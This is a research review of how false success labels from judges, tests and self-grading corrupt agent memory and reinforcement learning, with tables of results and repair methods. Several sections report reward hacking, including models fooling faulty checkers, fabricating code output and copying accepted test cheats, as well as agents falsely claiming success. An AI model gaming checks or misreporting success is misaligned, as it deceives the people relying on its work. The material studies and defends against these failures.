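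Results with Qwen may exaggerate how well training works when rewards are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29 points on the same benchmark. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards, possibly because Qwen had already seen many of the test problems and they had not. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

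A model's real mistakes also harm training more than random errors do. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a model's own answers, verified to be wrong, as labels. With half the labels wrong, five training methods, including some designed to handle errors, did no better than the standard one. On a set of competition problems, performance began to collapse after 400 training steps.

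Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of a judge's preferences in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on arithmetic problems with an accurate checker, then changed the checker to accept any answer containing a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy was 85.6% with the accurate checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

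The difference came from the habits associated with each word. The model could say "Certainly" and still reason soundly, and it stopped improving once every answer passed. To use "python", it wrote computer code and made up the output. The initial share of wrong answers that passed did not predict how much damage the training did. A harmful habit usually took over only if the model already showed it fairly often, and rarer habits tended to disappear.

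False failures were much less harmful, even when they followed a rule. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Switching languages avoided the error without interfering with the task. If a judge rejects all attempts at one kind of task, the model has no similar workaround and learns nothing about that task.

A model can exploit the errors of a language model judge in the same way. In another experiment in the review, the judge tended to accept answers that began like a chain of reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were only the words "Thought Process:". If a judge tends to accept attempts that end with a confident message, training on its verdicts could similarly make an agent claim success more often.

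### Undoing what a model has learned

An operator can delete an entry from an agent's memory, although other records it influenced may reintroduce the error. Training changes the model's weights instead, so there is no entry to delete. Wilson and colleagues found that, at normal batch sizes, a problem's own contribution to an update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that problem. The effect of one false success is therefore spread over weights that the model uses for many other tasks, and an operator cannot find it by looking at the task where the error occurred.

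The surest remedy is to go back to weights saved before the bad episodes and train again without those episodes. This also discards anything useful the model has learned since. The developer must have kept both the old weights and a record of which episodes went into each update.

Further training with accurate labels can restore a model's performance without removing its habit of fooling a faulty checker. When Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty checker and an accurate one, using the accurate one every tenth step prevented most of the performance loss from mild errors. They had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse. In most cases, the model still learned to include the word that fooled the faulty checker, but combined it with correct reasoning.

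Researchers have also tried to suppress a habit by targeting the model's internal activity. In a case described by Gupta and Joshi, they found a pattern of activity linked to cheating on programming tests. Blocking this pattern while the model wrote its answers reduced cheating only from 99.9% to 72.3%, while penalizing it during training reduced cheating to 24.9%.

A few bad examples can start such a habit. In another study from the review, six models were trained to imitate a set of solutions, only 1.2% of which involved cheating, and two began to cheat within the first 100 steps of later reinforcement learning. Selecting the solutions by their true outcomes before the models imitated them prevented this.

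## What external verifiers add and where they fail

Researchers can measure the value of accurate success labels by running the same agent several times and changing only the rule for what enters its memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this with three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records. Another plans a car's path for the next few seconds and succeeds if the path stays close to the correct one. The third reads data about network traffic and identifies the type of attack.

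Each agent began with 100 to 180 stored episodes and then worked through between 1,200 and about 2,400 tasks. Depending on the rule being tested, it added to its memory no new episodes, all of them, only those that a model approved, or only those that matched the ground truth. The paper calls the last rule human evaluation, but the researchers simulated the human by comparing each result with the correct answer, so the rule represents a reviewer who never makes a mistake.

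| New episodes in memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the ground truth | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The driving agent added about 1,000 episodes to its memory whether they were selected by the model's approval or by the ground truth, so the 14-point difference comes from which episodes it added rather than how many. The agent did worse with the episodes the model approved than with no new memories.

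Even poor labels can help, as they did for the hospital agent. With the model's own labels, the system stored about 1,780 episodes as successes, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58% of the stored episodes were false successes. Accuracy was still 31%, compared with 13% when the system stored every episode. The model approved an episode whenever it had declared the task complete, so the filter probably helped by removing attempts that never reached an answer. Accurate labels raised accuracy by another 7.5 points.

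### Copying retrieved episodes

False successes do harm because agents imitate what they retrieve. Xiong and colleagues measured how similar each new task was to the retrieved one, and how similar the agent's new output was to the stored output. For the hospital agent, they measured output similarity with a tool for detecting copied code. The more similar the tasks were, the more similar the outputs were, a pattern they call experience-following.

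This correlation does not prove copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. In a more direct test, the driving agent retrieved the same episodes, but with correct paths in place of the stored ones. Its performance improved at once, so errors in the stored paths had been hurting it. The gap between performance with stored and correct paths widened over time when the memory accepted every episode or relied on the model's approval, and gradually closed when the memory used accurate labels.

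Errors in a fixed memory can also spread to new tasks. When the researchers added random errors to the driving agent's starting examples and stored nothing new, its performance fell sharply within 500 tasks.

### Deleting episodes by their results

A system can also use success labels to decide which episodes to delete from memory. One rule that Xiong and colleagues tested deletes an episode if it has been retrieved at least five times and the agent's average score on the tasks it was retrieved for is low. The same source of labels then controls both additions and deletions.

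| Agent | Model's labels: without → with deletion | Accurate labels: without → with deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 31.4% → 32.0% | 38.9% → 42.7% |
| Driving | 37.0% → 34.0% | 50.9% → 51.8% |
| Network attacks | 60.7% → 53.1% | 63.3% → 67.7% |

Deleting episodes helped all three agents when the labels were accurate, but hurt two of them when the labels came from the model. When the model judges a later attempt, a wrong rejection counts against a useful episode, and a wrong pass helps keep a harmful one.

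An operator without reliable labels can still keep an agent's memory small. One rule ignored the labels and deleted episodes that the agent rarely retrieved. It shrank the memories by 60% to 85% and never lowered performance by more than 1.5 percentage points.

### What true labels do not fix

Accurate labels did much less for two of the systems described earlier, AWM and ReasoningBank. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) gave both systems the benchmark's own results instead of a judge's labels. They ran each version three times with GPT-5-mini, in the usual task order and in two shuffled orders. The table gives average success rates on WebArena.

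| Order of tasks | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| First shuffle | 54.8% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| Second shuffle | 54.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points with tasks in the usual order, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), and three more runs were also inconclusive (p = 0.07). When the tasks were shuffled, it lost 4.5 points on average. The usual order tends to put easy tasks first, so the early lessons come mostly from successes. In a shuffled order, the agent meets hard tasks sooner and may fill its memory with lessons from failures it does not understand.

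Shuffling does not always hurt performance. On VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks involve images, ReasoningBank gained 0.7 to 1.5 points in all three orders. The results from Ye and colleagues show that true labels are not enough for a reliable gain, but they cannot show how much those labels helped, because the systems were not also run with a judge's labels.

They also cast doubt on small gains measured in a single run, the method most earlier studies of web agents used to test memory. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank.

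Many stored lessons were sensible but useless to this agent. Some of the advice was to get data through an API, although the agent could only use a browser. Other advice was to ask the user for confirmation, but no user was there to reply, so an agent that followed it could wait until it ran out of time. The model that wrote the lessons had no information about either limit.

Ambiguous requests caused other bad lessons. One user mentioned teeth grinding and asked the agent to "show me something that could alleviate the problem". The task was to find a mouth guard in a web shop, but the agent gave medical advice without opening the shop. The benchmark correctly marked this as a failure. The lesson the model generated was that the agent should have asked about symptoms and dental history first.

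The agent could also learn a bad method from a true success. In one task, it had to check whether a drive from Pittsburgh's airport to a university would take less than an hour. The map site did not show a route, so the agent calculated the straight-line distance, added 30% and estimated the time. It correctly answered yes. The system stored the method as a fallback for routes, and the earlier it did so in a run, the more often later attempts retrieved the method.

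Ye and colleagues then also gave the lesson-writing model the benchmark's scoring criteria, a record of which clicks and text entries had failed, and instructions not to recommend unsupported actions. ReasoningBank's success rate rose by 2.9 points in the first shuffled order and 1.1 in the second, but it stayed below the rate without memory. They report that the change recovered 31% of the loss, although these averages imply about 44%. A deployed system could use the record of failed actions and the instructions, but it would not have the scoring criteria.

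### What each kind of verifier observes

Every verifier checks only part of what happened, and its errors depend on which part. In that experiment, for example, one of the supposedly true labels was wrong. A user asked how much they had spent at a shop on a certain day, and the agent found no orders and answered $0.00. The benchmark's program looked for "0", treated "0.00" as a different word and marked the answer as a failure. The model then wrote a lesson about checking for purchases under other accounts.

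| Verifier | What it observes | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Whether code runs, and any error messages | Very little if the agent already works in code | Wrong results that cause no error |
| Unit tests | Outputs for selected inputs | Writing the tests and the expected outputs | Faults on other inputs, and valid solutions the author did not foresee |
| State check | Stored records after the attempt | Access to the data, and a query for each kind of task | Side effects and conditions outside the query |
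| Answer matching | The text of the final answer | A correct answer for every task | Correct answers in other words, and right answers from bad methods |
| Person | Whatever the reviewer inspects | Time and expertise | Details that are hard to see, and the user's unstated wishes |

Execution takes the fewest resources of these checks where it is available, and it can make the others less necessary. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) let an agent retry a task if judges built from its own model rejected the first attempt. The second attempt raised scores by 15 points on customer-service tasks but by only 1 to 3 points on AppWorld, where the agent writes code and sees the errors it causes. However, execution cannot catch a query that counts orders when it should count customers, because the query runs normally.

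A state check can catch that kind of error only if the person who wrote the check thought of it. For example, a check that only looks for an order in size 42 would pass an agent that bought two pairs of the running shoes.

### Valid work that web rules reject

Web benchmarks usually combine answer matching with state checks. AgentRewardBench (Lù et al.) compared these rules with experts' verdicts. When the rules passed an attempt, the experts agreed 84% of the time, more often than they did with any of the 12 LLM judges in the study. But the rules passed only 56% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. In one case, a user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the rule rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name by itself.

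Errors of this kind can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, the experts found that GPT-4o had completed 42% of its tasks and Qwen2.5-VL 33%, but the rule-based evaluation scored GPT-4o at 26% and Qwen2.5-VL at 30%.

If the rules were used to choose successes for a memory, 16% of the chosen runs would actually be failures, compared with 30% for the best judge, but the rules would reject almost half of the real successes. AWM would only lose those successes, but ReasoningBank could turn them into false warnings.

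### Wrong patches that pass software tests

Tests for real software usually come from its developers, who wrote them to check one particular repair. SWE-bench reuses these tests to score agents' patches, which can be wrong in ways the developers did not anticipate.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a model write extra tests and looked for patches that behaved differently from the developers' own. One task concerned a function that fits a curve to two lists of paired numbers and has to handle missing values. One agent's patch removed missing values from each list separately. This worked in the original test, where both numbers of a pair were missing, but the new test exposed that the patch leaves lists of different lengths when only one number is missing.

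In two subsets of SWE-bench, UTBoost found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had recorded as passing. Weak tests missed some failures, and the program that reads the test results missed others because it misread names that ran over two lines. The extra tests cost about $1.60 per task in model fees, and two researchers reviewed the disagreements by hand.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later found many more weak tests. It first added tests for code that the original tests never reached. It then had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed, and added tests to reject those. On SWE-Bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality, this strengthened the tests for half of the tasks. Of the 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (20%) failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8%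 to 62.2%.

Other estimates of how often tests pass a wrong patch vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-Bench Verified in which 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites another study in which 30% of passing patches behaved differently from the developers' version, though that does not always make them wrong. The studies use different agents and different definitions of a wrong patch, so a single error rate for software tests would be misleading.

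Even 20% contamination is lower than that of most judges described earlier, but the errors are systematic. In one SWE-bench task, a database password had to be converted to text before the program could use it. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that omitted the conversion passed. If an agent stored such a patch as a success and copied it, the copy could pass because of the same gap in the tests.

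Weak tests are more likely to let a wrong patch through when an agent can try repeatedly. If each wrong patch has an independent 10% chance of passing, an agent that cannot solve the task still has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the tests an agent sees while it works from those a developer holds back for the final decision.

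They also describe a case from before language agents, in which the software under repair was the interpreter for the PHP programming language. The test setup was faulty because it used the patched interpreter to run the checks, so the patch could affect its own test results.

### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also be too strict. For example, a test may require a particular error message or function name that the task never mentions. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches, 45 of which differed from the developers' version, some by changing a different part of the code. A test tied to the details of one solution could reject such patches.

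Human screening does not remove all of these tests. For SWE-Bench Verified, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept the 500 without major problems. OpenAI later examined 138 of these that its o3 model did not solve consistently. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions. This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks that a strong model keeps failing are more likely to be faulty, but those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of the 500.

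The harder SWE-Bench Pro has also had faulty tasks. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. Four combinations of model and coding tool then attempted every task, and a model judged whether the agent or the task had caused each failure. These audits flagged 200 of the 731 tasks. The developers repaired some and removed others, leaving 642.

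Each test added to catch wrong patches can also reject a valid one. To limit this, SWE-ABS used a model to find and generalize tests that depended on details of the original repair. The model could still have missed some of these tests, so a few of the 2,184 rejected patches may have been correct.

### Passing a test by cheating

An agent can also exploit a faulty test deliberately. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without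 that sentence.

Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code and whether the tests had accepted it. This resembles a memory of past episodes with success labels. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Agents copied the cheat in all 84 cases when it came from a teammate, and in 72 of 84 when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt.

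How often agents cheated varied widely by model. When the record held an accepted cheat, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record held an accepted cheat.

Correcting the label afterwards only partly reduced copying. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, a model reviewed the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass a test that legitimate code cannot pass. An operator who finds such an episode in memory should probably remove it, not just relabel it as a failure.

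The habit carried over to new problems when the agent kept its earlier conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. However, the altered tests in Liang and colleagues' experiments showed that notes are not always safer.

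Explicit warnings worked better than labels. When one agent cheated, 61 of 80 others did too. This number fell to 12 after another agent posted a message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule, and to 2 after a second message. A warning was much less effective if the record showed that the tests had accepted the cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

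These rates show that a test result can give a bad episode more influence than it would have had with no label. They do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because Vaid built every problem around a faulty test and planted most of the first cheats.

### Ten labels from an expert

A company that cannot afford a verifier for every task might ask an expert to check the first few. Asgari and colleagues simulated this with ten labelled tasks from each of five sets, three in customer service and two in AppWorld. The labels came from the benchmarks, so the simulated expert made only the mistakes already in the benchmarks. The researchers tested two ways of using the labels.

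In the first, GPT-5.5 wrote a small set of judges from the public instructions for each set of tasks. If the judges rejected the agent's first attempt at a task, the agent tried again, but it kept the first attempt unless the second scored clearly higher. Six of the ten labels were used to choose which judges to keep, how to combine their verdicts and how high to set the threshold. The other four were used to decide whether to adopt the change. In the second, ACE, the system that edits a list of advice, wrote its first entries from the ten attempts and their labels.

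| System | Without expert labels | With ten labels per set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with its own judges and a second attempt | 82.4% | 84.4% |
| Agent with ACE | 81.2% | 84.0% |

The plain agent scored 76.4%, so most of the improvement did not require the expert. ACE's gain of 2.8 points from the labels could easily have been chance. The judges' gain of 2.0 points was more consistent, but the labels may not have caused it. The labels changed only the judges for retail tasks, yet the gain was largest on AppWorld (3.2 points), where the labels changed nothing. The version without labels used newly written judges in each repeat, so keeping one fixed set may have helped more than the labels did.

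Ten labels also give little information about a judge's leniency. If the agent fails three of the ten tasks, the estimate of leniency depends on those three failures alone. A judge that passes half of all failures would still reject all three one time in eight, and would then appear never to pass a failure.

### One piece of feedback per task

A user can provide labels for longer than an expert, but will rarely evaluate several attempts at the same task. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that receive one score and one comment after each task. The tasks came in two series, 1,800 based on AI research papers and 2,000 based on office files. A model with a hidden list of criteria played the user.

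The method trains the model's weights on extra attempts that the user never sees. After the user responds to the first attempt, the agent tries the task seven more times in copies of the original files. A frozen copy of the original model turns the task, the first attempt and the user's feedback into a list of criteria, then scores the new attempts against it. Training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. This average excludes the user's score, which would look too low beside the others because the model tends to score more generously than the user.

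Tan and colleagues also worked out when extra attempts should help despite scoring errors. Suppose each score equals the true quality plus an error shared by the whole group and an individual error of at most ε. The shared error does not affect the ranking, and the attempt with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one. If the best of seven attempts is on average 0.2 better than a single attempt, choosing by score still improves on a single attempt if ε is below 0.1. This condition fails if the scoring model greatly overrates one kind of bad attempt, such as those with a confident final message, because the individual errors are large.

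The table shows how much the small model Gemma4-E4B-IT gained during deployment, in percentage points, compared with the same agent without any learning.

| Method | How it uses the feedback | Research tasks | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSkill | Writes reusable skills | −1.1 | −6.5 |
| CASCADE | Retrieves successful past cases | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | Trains on the attempt that the user scored | +5.6 | −0.4 |
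| Self-Rewarded Exploration | Trains on seven further attempts | +10.7 | +4.5 |

EvoSkill made the agent worse on both series even though its feedback came from outside the model. Tan and colleagues found that small models often did not read the stored skills and had trouble following them even when the skills were already in their instructions.

In a shorter test, the researchers made 20%, 50% or 80% of the feedback misleading. Even at 80%, the trained model did better than both the original and a model trained with criteria written from the task description alone. This suggests that some of the benefit came from seeing the first attempt and its results, not from the user's verdict on it. Tan and colleagues call their feedback an idealized simplification. The simulated user knew exactly what a good result required and commented after every task, whereas a real user may notice a wrong figure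 in a report weeks later or never.

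## Catching false successes when no ground truth is available

When no test or answer key exists, an operator can get a second opinion on each success label. This helps only if the second opinion is often right where the first was wrong. For example, the database agent counted orders when the user had asked about customers, and a stronger model that misreads the question in the same way will also approve the query. A coin toss would not repeat the misreading, but it would give no information about whether the query is correct.

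### Two requirements for a second opinion

Asadolahi and colleagues turn this into a condition with two parts, which they call the Error-Independence Assumption. For each episode, let U be the truth (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), r the first judge's score and V the second judge's score. The two judges' errors are then

b = r − U and ν = V − U

The second judge's score V should correlate strongly with the truth U, and its error ν should correlate as little as possible with the first judge's error b. The operator needs a sample of episodes with known outcomes to measure these correlations, and can then use the second judge on episodes with unknown outcomes.

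Asadolahi and colleagues tested seven sources of a second opinion on the 300 factual answers described earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5 had labelled 144 of these answers correct, but 129 of those were wrong. The system lowered the stored score wherever the second opinion disagreed with a positive label. Before this repair, the stored scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

| Second opinion | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's | Stored scores' correlation with the truth after repair |
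|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku answers again several times | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Haiku as an adversarial judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Averaging the GPT models did not help, because the errors of the two strongest had a correlation of 0.69. When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even the best weighting of the three, chosen using the correct answers, reached a correlation of only 0.42 with the truth.

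The check against retrieved evidence lowered the scores of 123 of the 144 supposedly correct answers, and all 123 were wrong. Of the 21 answers still trusted, 15 were correct and 6 were wrong, so the share of trusted answers that were wrong fell from 90% to 29%. Lowering 123 scores at random would have removed about 13 of the 15 correct answers and left that share at about 90%.

These questions were extremely hard for the agent, Haiku. The published correlations imply that it got only about 16 of the 300 right. The GPT models had to judge the answers from memory, so they may have failed because they did not know the facts, rather than because they shared Haiku's particular mistakes. Looking up evidence supplies missing facts, so these questions were an unusually favourable test of that method. All three pooled judges also came from one developer, so the test provides little evidence about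 panels of unrelated models.

### How much error a second opinion can remove

Asadolahi and colleagues also derive how much a second opinion can improve the stored scores. Suppose the system moves each score a fraction α of the way toward the second judge's score. The second judge's error has a part that repeats the first judge's error and a part η that is unrelated to it:

ν = βb + η

If β is 0.5, the second judge repeats half of the first judge's error on average. After the move, the remaining error b′ has the variance

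Var(b′) = (1 − α(1−β))² Var(b) + α² Var(η)

Variance measures how much the errors differ between episodes. It ignores any amount by which a judge overrates every episode equally, since that would not change which episodes look best. The first term is what remains of the original error, and the second is new error that the second judge introduces. If β is 1 or more, the first term cannot shrink, so moving the scores can only make them worse. With the best choice of α, the share of the variance that disappears is

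(1−β)² Var(b) / ((1−β)² Var(b) + Var(η))

If Var(b) is twice Var(η), a second judge with β = 0 removes 67% of the variance. This share falls to 33% at β = 0.5, 7% at β = 0.8 and 0% at β = 1.

Asadolahi and colleagues say that repair requires independent errors. Their formula supports a weaker claim, because a second judge that repeats only part of the first judge's error still removes some of it. The small improvement from GPT-5.4 is consistent with this.

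### Do different models make different mistakes?

Other studies have found shared errors well beyond one set of factual questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes among k judges is

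k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.39, this gives 2.2 votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never be.

People also disagree on many of these items, so some of the errors are debatable. But Kohli again found about two effective votes on a task with fixed answers, choosing the better of two responses. Agreement was still informative, since the majority was right on 91% of unanimous items and 63% of the rest. An operator without ground truth also cannot know which judge is best, so a panel may still be sensible.

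Legal questions gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so replacing a judge with a stronger one may help less than its accuracy suggests.

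Choosing a judge from another developer seems to help only slightly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two judges both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each judge accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, then 9.8% of false claims pass both judges. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%. Lowering each judge's acceptance rate to 15% while ρ stays at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

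Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 15 open models, using simple classifiers that label claims true or false based on each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

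They also propose a check that needs no labels. It presents a judge with a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two judges that both accept the pair must share an error. On three sets of claims, 8% to 37% of those that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and this check could prove errors in 2% to 11%.

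An operator could adapt the check to agents by asking a judge, in separate calls, whether the order was for size 42 and whether it was for another size. The check would expose a judge that approves everything, because that judge would answer yes to both questions. It would miss a judge that consistently misreads "last month", because that judge accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one without contradicting itself.

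All of these studies used short texts, not records of agents at work. Advani's five judges did poorly on agents' episodes, as described earlier, but Advani did not report whether the judges failed on the same episodes.

### Repairing a database agent's memory

A database agent's work offers evidence that does not depend on a model's opinion, because the system can run each query. Asadolahi and colleagues built a repair method called LUCID around three warning signs:

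- The query crashes, takes more than 30 seconds or gives different results when the system runs it twice.
- It returns nothing, or only empty values, although the question expects an answer.
- It filters on a name or other text value that does not appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied the value from an earlier episode.

If any sign appears, LUCID changes the episode's label from success to failure. The query stays in memory, where the agent can read it as an example of what not to do. The method makes no additional model calls and has no access to the correct query.

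The test used the BIRD questions described earlier, in two orders. The agents with and without repair differed only in their stored labels.

| Memory | First run | Second run | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded, with repair | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The repair added more accuracy than the self-graded memory had added. The gain's 95% confidence intervals were 0.2 to 3.6 points in the first run and 2.1 to 5.6 in the second, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. LUCID relabels some false successes, which in effect makes the judge less lenient. This should also lower the level of contamination at which the loop described earlier settles.

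The experiment does not show that the three signs were essential. Asadolahi and colleagues did not run this agent with the same number of labels changed at random, so part of the gain could come from the agent relying less on its memory in general. They also did not test the simpler fix of letting the agent rewrite a query as soon as it crashes or returns nothing.

LUCID misses many errors, including the query that counts orders instead of customers, which shows none of the three signs. It can also flag correct work, such as a query that looks for the code "DE" when the question mentions Germany.

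### How precise the warnings must be

A repair method can miss many false successes and still help, provided that most of the episodes it flags are really wrong. Let ρ now stand for that share, the precision of the flags. Let g be the average gain from demoting a wrong episode and h the average loss from demoting a good one. The expected effect of one flag is

ρg − (1−ρ)h

This is positive when ρg is greater than (1−ρ)h. Adding ρh to both sides gives ρ(g+h) > h, so flagging helps when

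ρ > h/(g+h)

Suppose that demoting a wrong query prevents two later mistakes on average, while demoting a good one causes six because good examples are scarce. Demoting flagged queries then reduces mistakes overall only if more than 6/(2+6), or 75%, of them are wrong. If 90 of 100 flagged queries are wrong, demoting all 100 prevents 180 mistakes and causes 60. If only 70 are wrong, it prevents 140 and causes 180.

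Of the 649 episodes LUCID flagged, 90% were wrong, compared with about 46% of all episodes in the memory. Asadolahi and colleagues compare the 90% with a threshold of 50%, which assumes that the harm from demoting a good episode equals the benefit of demoting a bad one, but they measured neither. At 90% precision, demotion helps overall unless the harm is more than nine times the benefit.

High precision can be misleading when nearly everything in memory is wrong. In the test with factual questions, about 89% of the randomly demoted answers were wrong, so random demotion was almost as precise as LUCID. But it also removed nearly all the correct answers, and the scores' correlation with the truth fell by 0.16. An operator should therefore compare the flags' precision with the share of errors in the whole memory.

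### Training a detector on a few known cases

For customer-service episodes, which may show no crash or empty result, Advani trained simple detectors that look for words and word pairs typical of false successes. On tasks outside the training data, one detector had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best language model judge. Advani also reports an AUROC of 0.95 for AppWorld, but there the detector separated false successes from failures the agent had admitted, a distinction the agent's own status field already makes.

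When Advani flagged the most suspicious 10% of customer-service episodes, the detector caught 72% of the false successes, and half of the flagged episodes were false alarms. This recall isn't comparable with the 13% that the best judge achieved when flagging the same share of episodes, because false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test episodes and nearly half of the judge's test episodes. A precision of 50% is enough to choose episodes for human review, but automatic demotion at that precision merely breaks even if g and h are equal. Flagging the top 5% raised precision to 72% and still caught 51% of the false successes.

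The detector depends on labels from the domain where it will be used. A detector trained on airline tasks and used on retail tasks, or the reverse, had an AUROC of at most 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83. The detector could also stop working if agents changed their style. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in confident language changed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases, for both detectors and judges.

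### Asking different models to approve each lesson

An operator can also check the lesson before it enters memory. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies the "Self-Confirmation Trap", in which a stored lesson endorses an error the agent made during the attempt. In the paper's example, company rules forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. When the agent tries this, the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again.

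The Execute–Distill–Verify method has three stages, none of which uses the correct answers. First, two different models each attempt the task twice without seeing each other's work. A third model then compares all four attempts, along with the rules and the tools' responses, and proposes lessons. Finally, the first two models separately review each lesson against the same evidence, and the system stores the lesson only if both approve.

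Three people checked the stored lessons from four methods without knowing which method had produced each one. The lessons came from retail customer-service tasks with at least one failed attempt.

| Method | Stored lessons that endorse an error |
|---|---|
| The agent reflects on its own single attempt | 22% |
| ReasoningBank | 16% |
| ReasoningBank, comparing four attempts by one model | 11% |
| Execute–Distill–Verify | 5% |

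Such lessons do harm when the agent retrieves them. In selected cases, the agent succeeded in 40% of 60 runs when it saw the false lesson, 55% when the lesson was removed and 65% when it was corrected.

To measure the review stage separately, Zhu and colleagues applied several selection rules to the same set of proposed lessons:

| Lessons the system stores | Correct, among those stored | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons rejected |
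|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Those the first reviewer approves | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Those the second reviewer approves | 92% | 88% | 68% |
| Those both approve | 96.5% | 82% | 88% |
| A random selection of the same size | 80% | 68% | 32% |

Requiring both approvals made the system discard 18% of the correct lessons. The review stage still seems worthwhile, since it raised the agent's success rate from 87.1% to 88.6% on the retail tasks the memory came from. On new tasks in three customer-service domains, the agent averaged 76.4% without memory, 81.1% with the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank and 85.1% with the full method.

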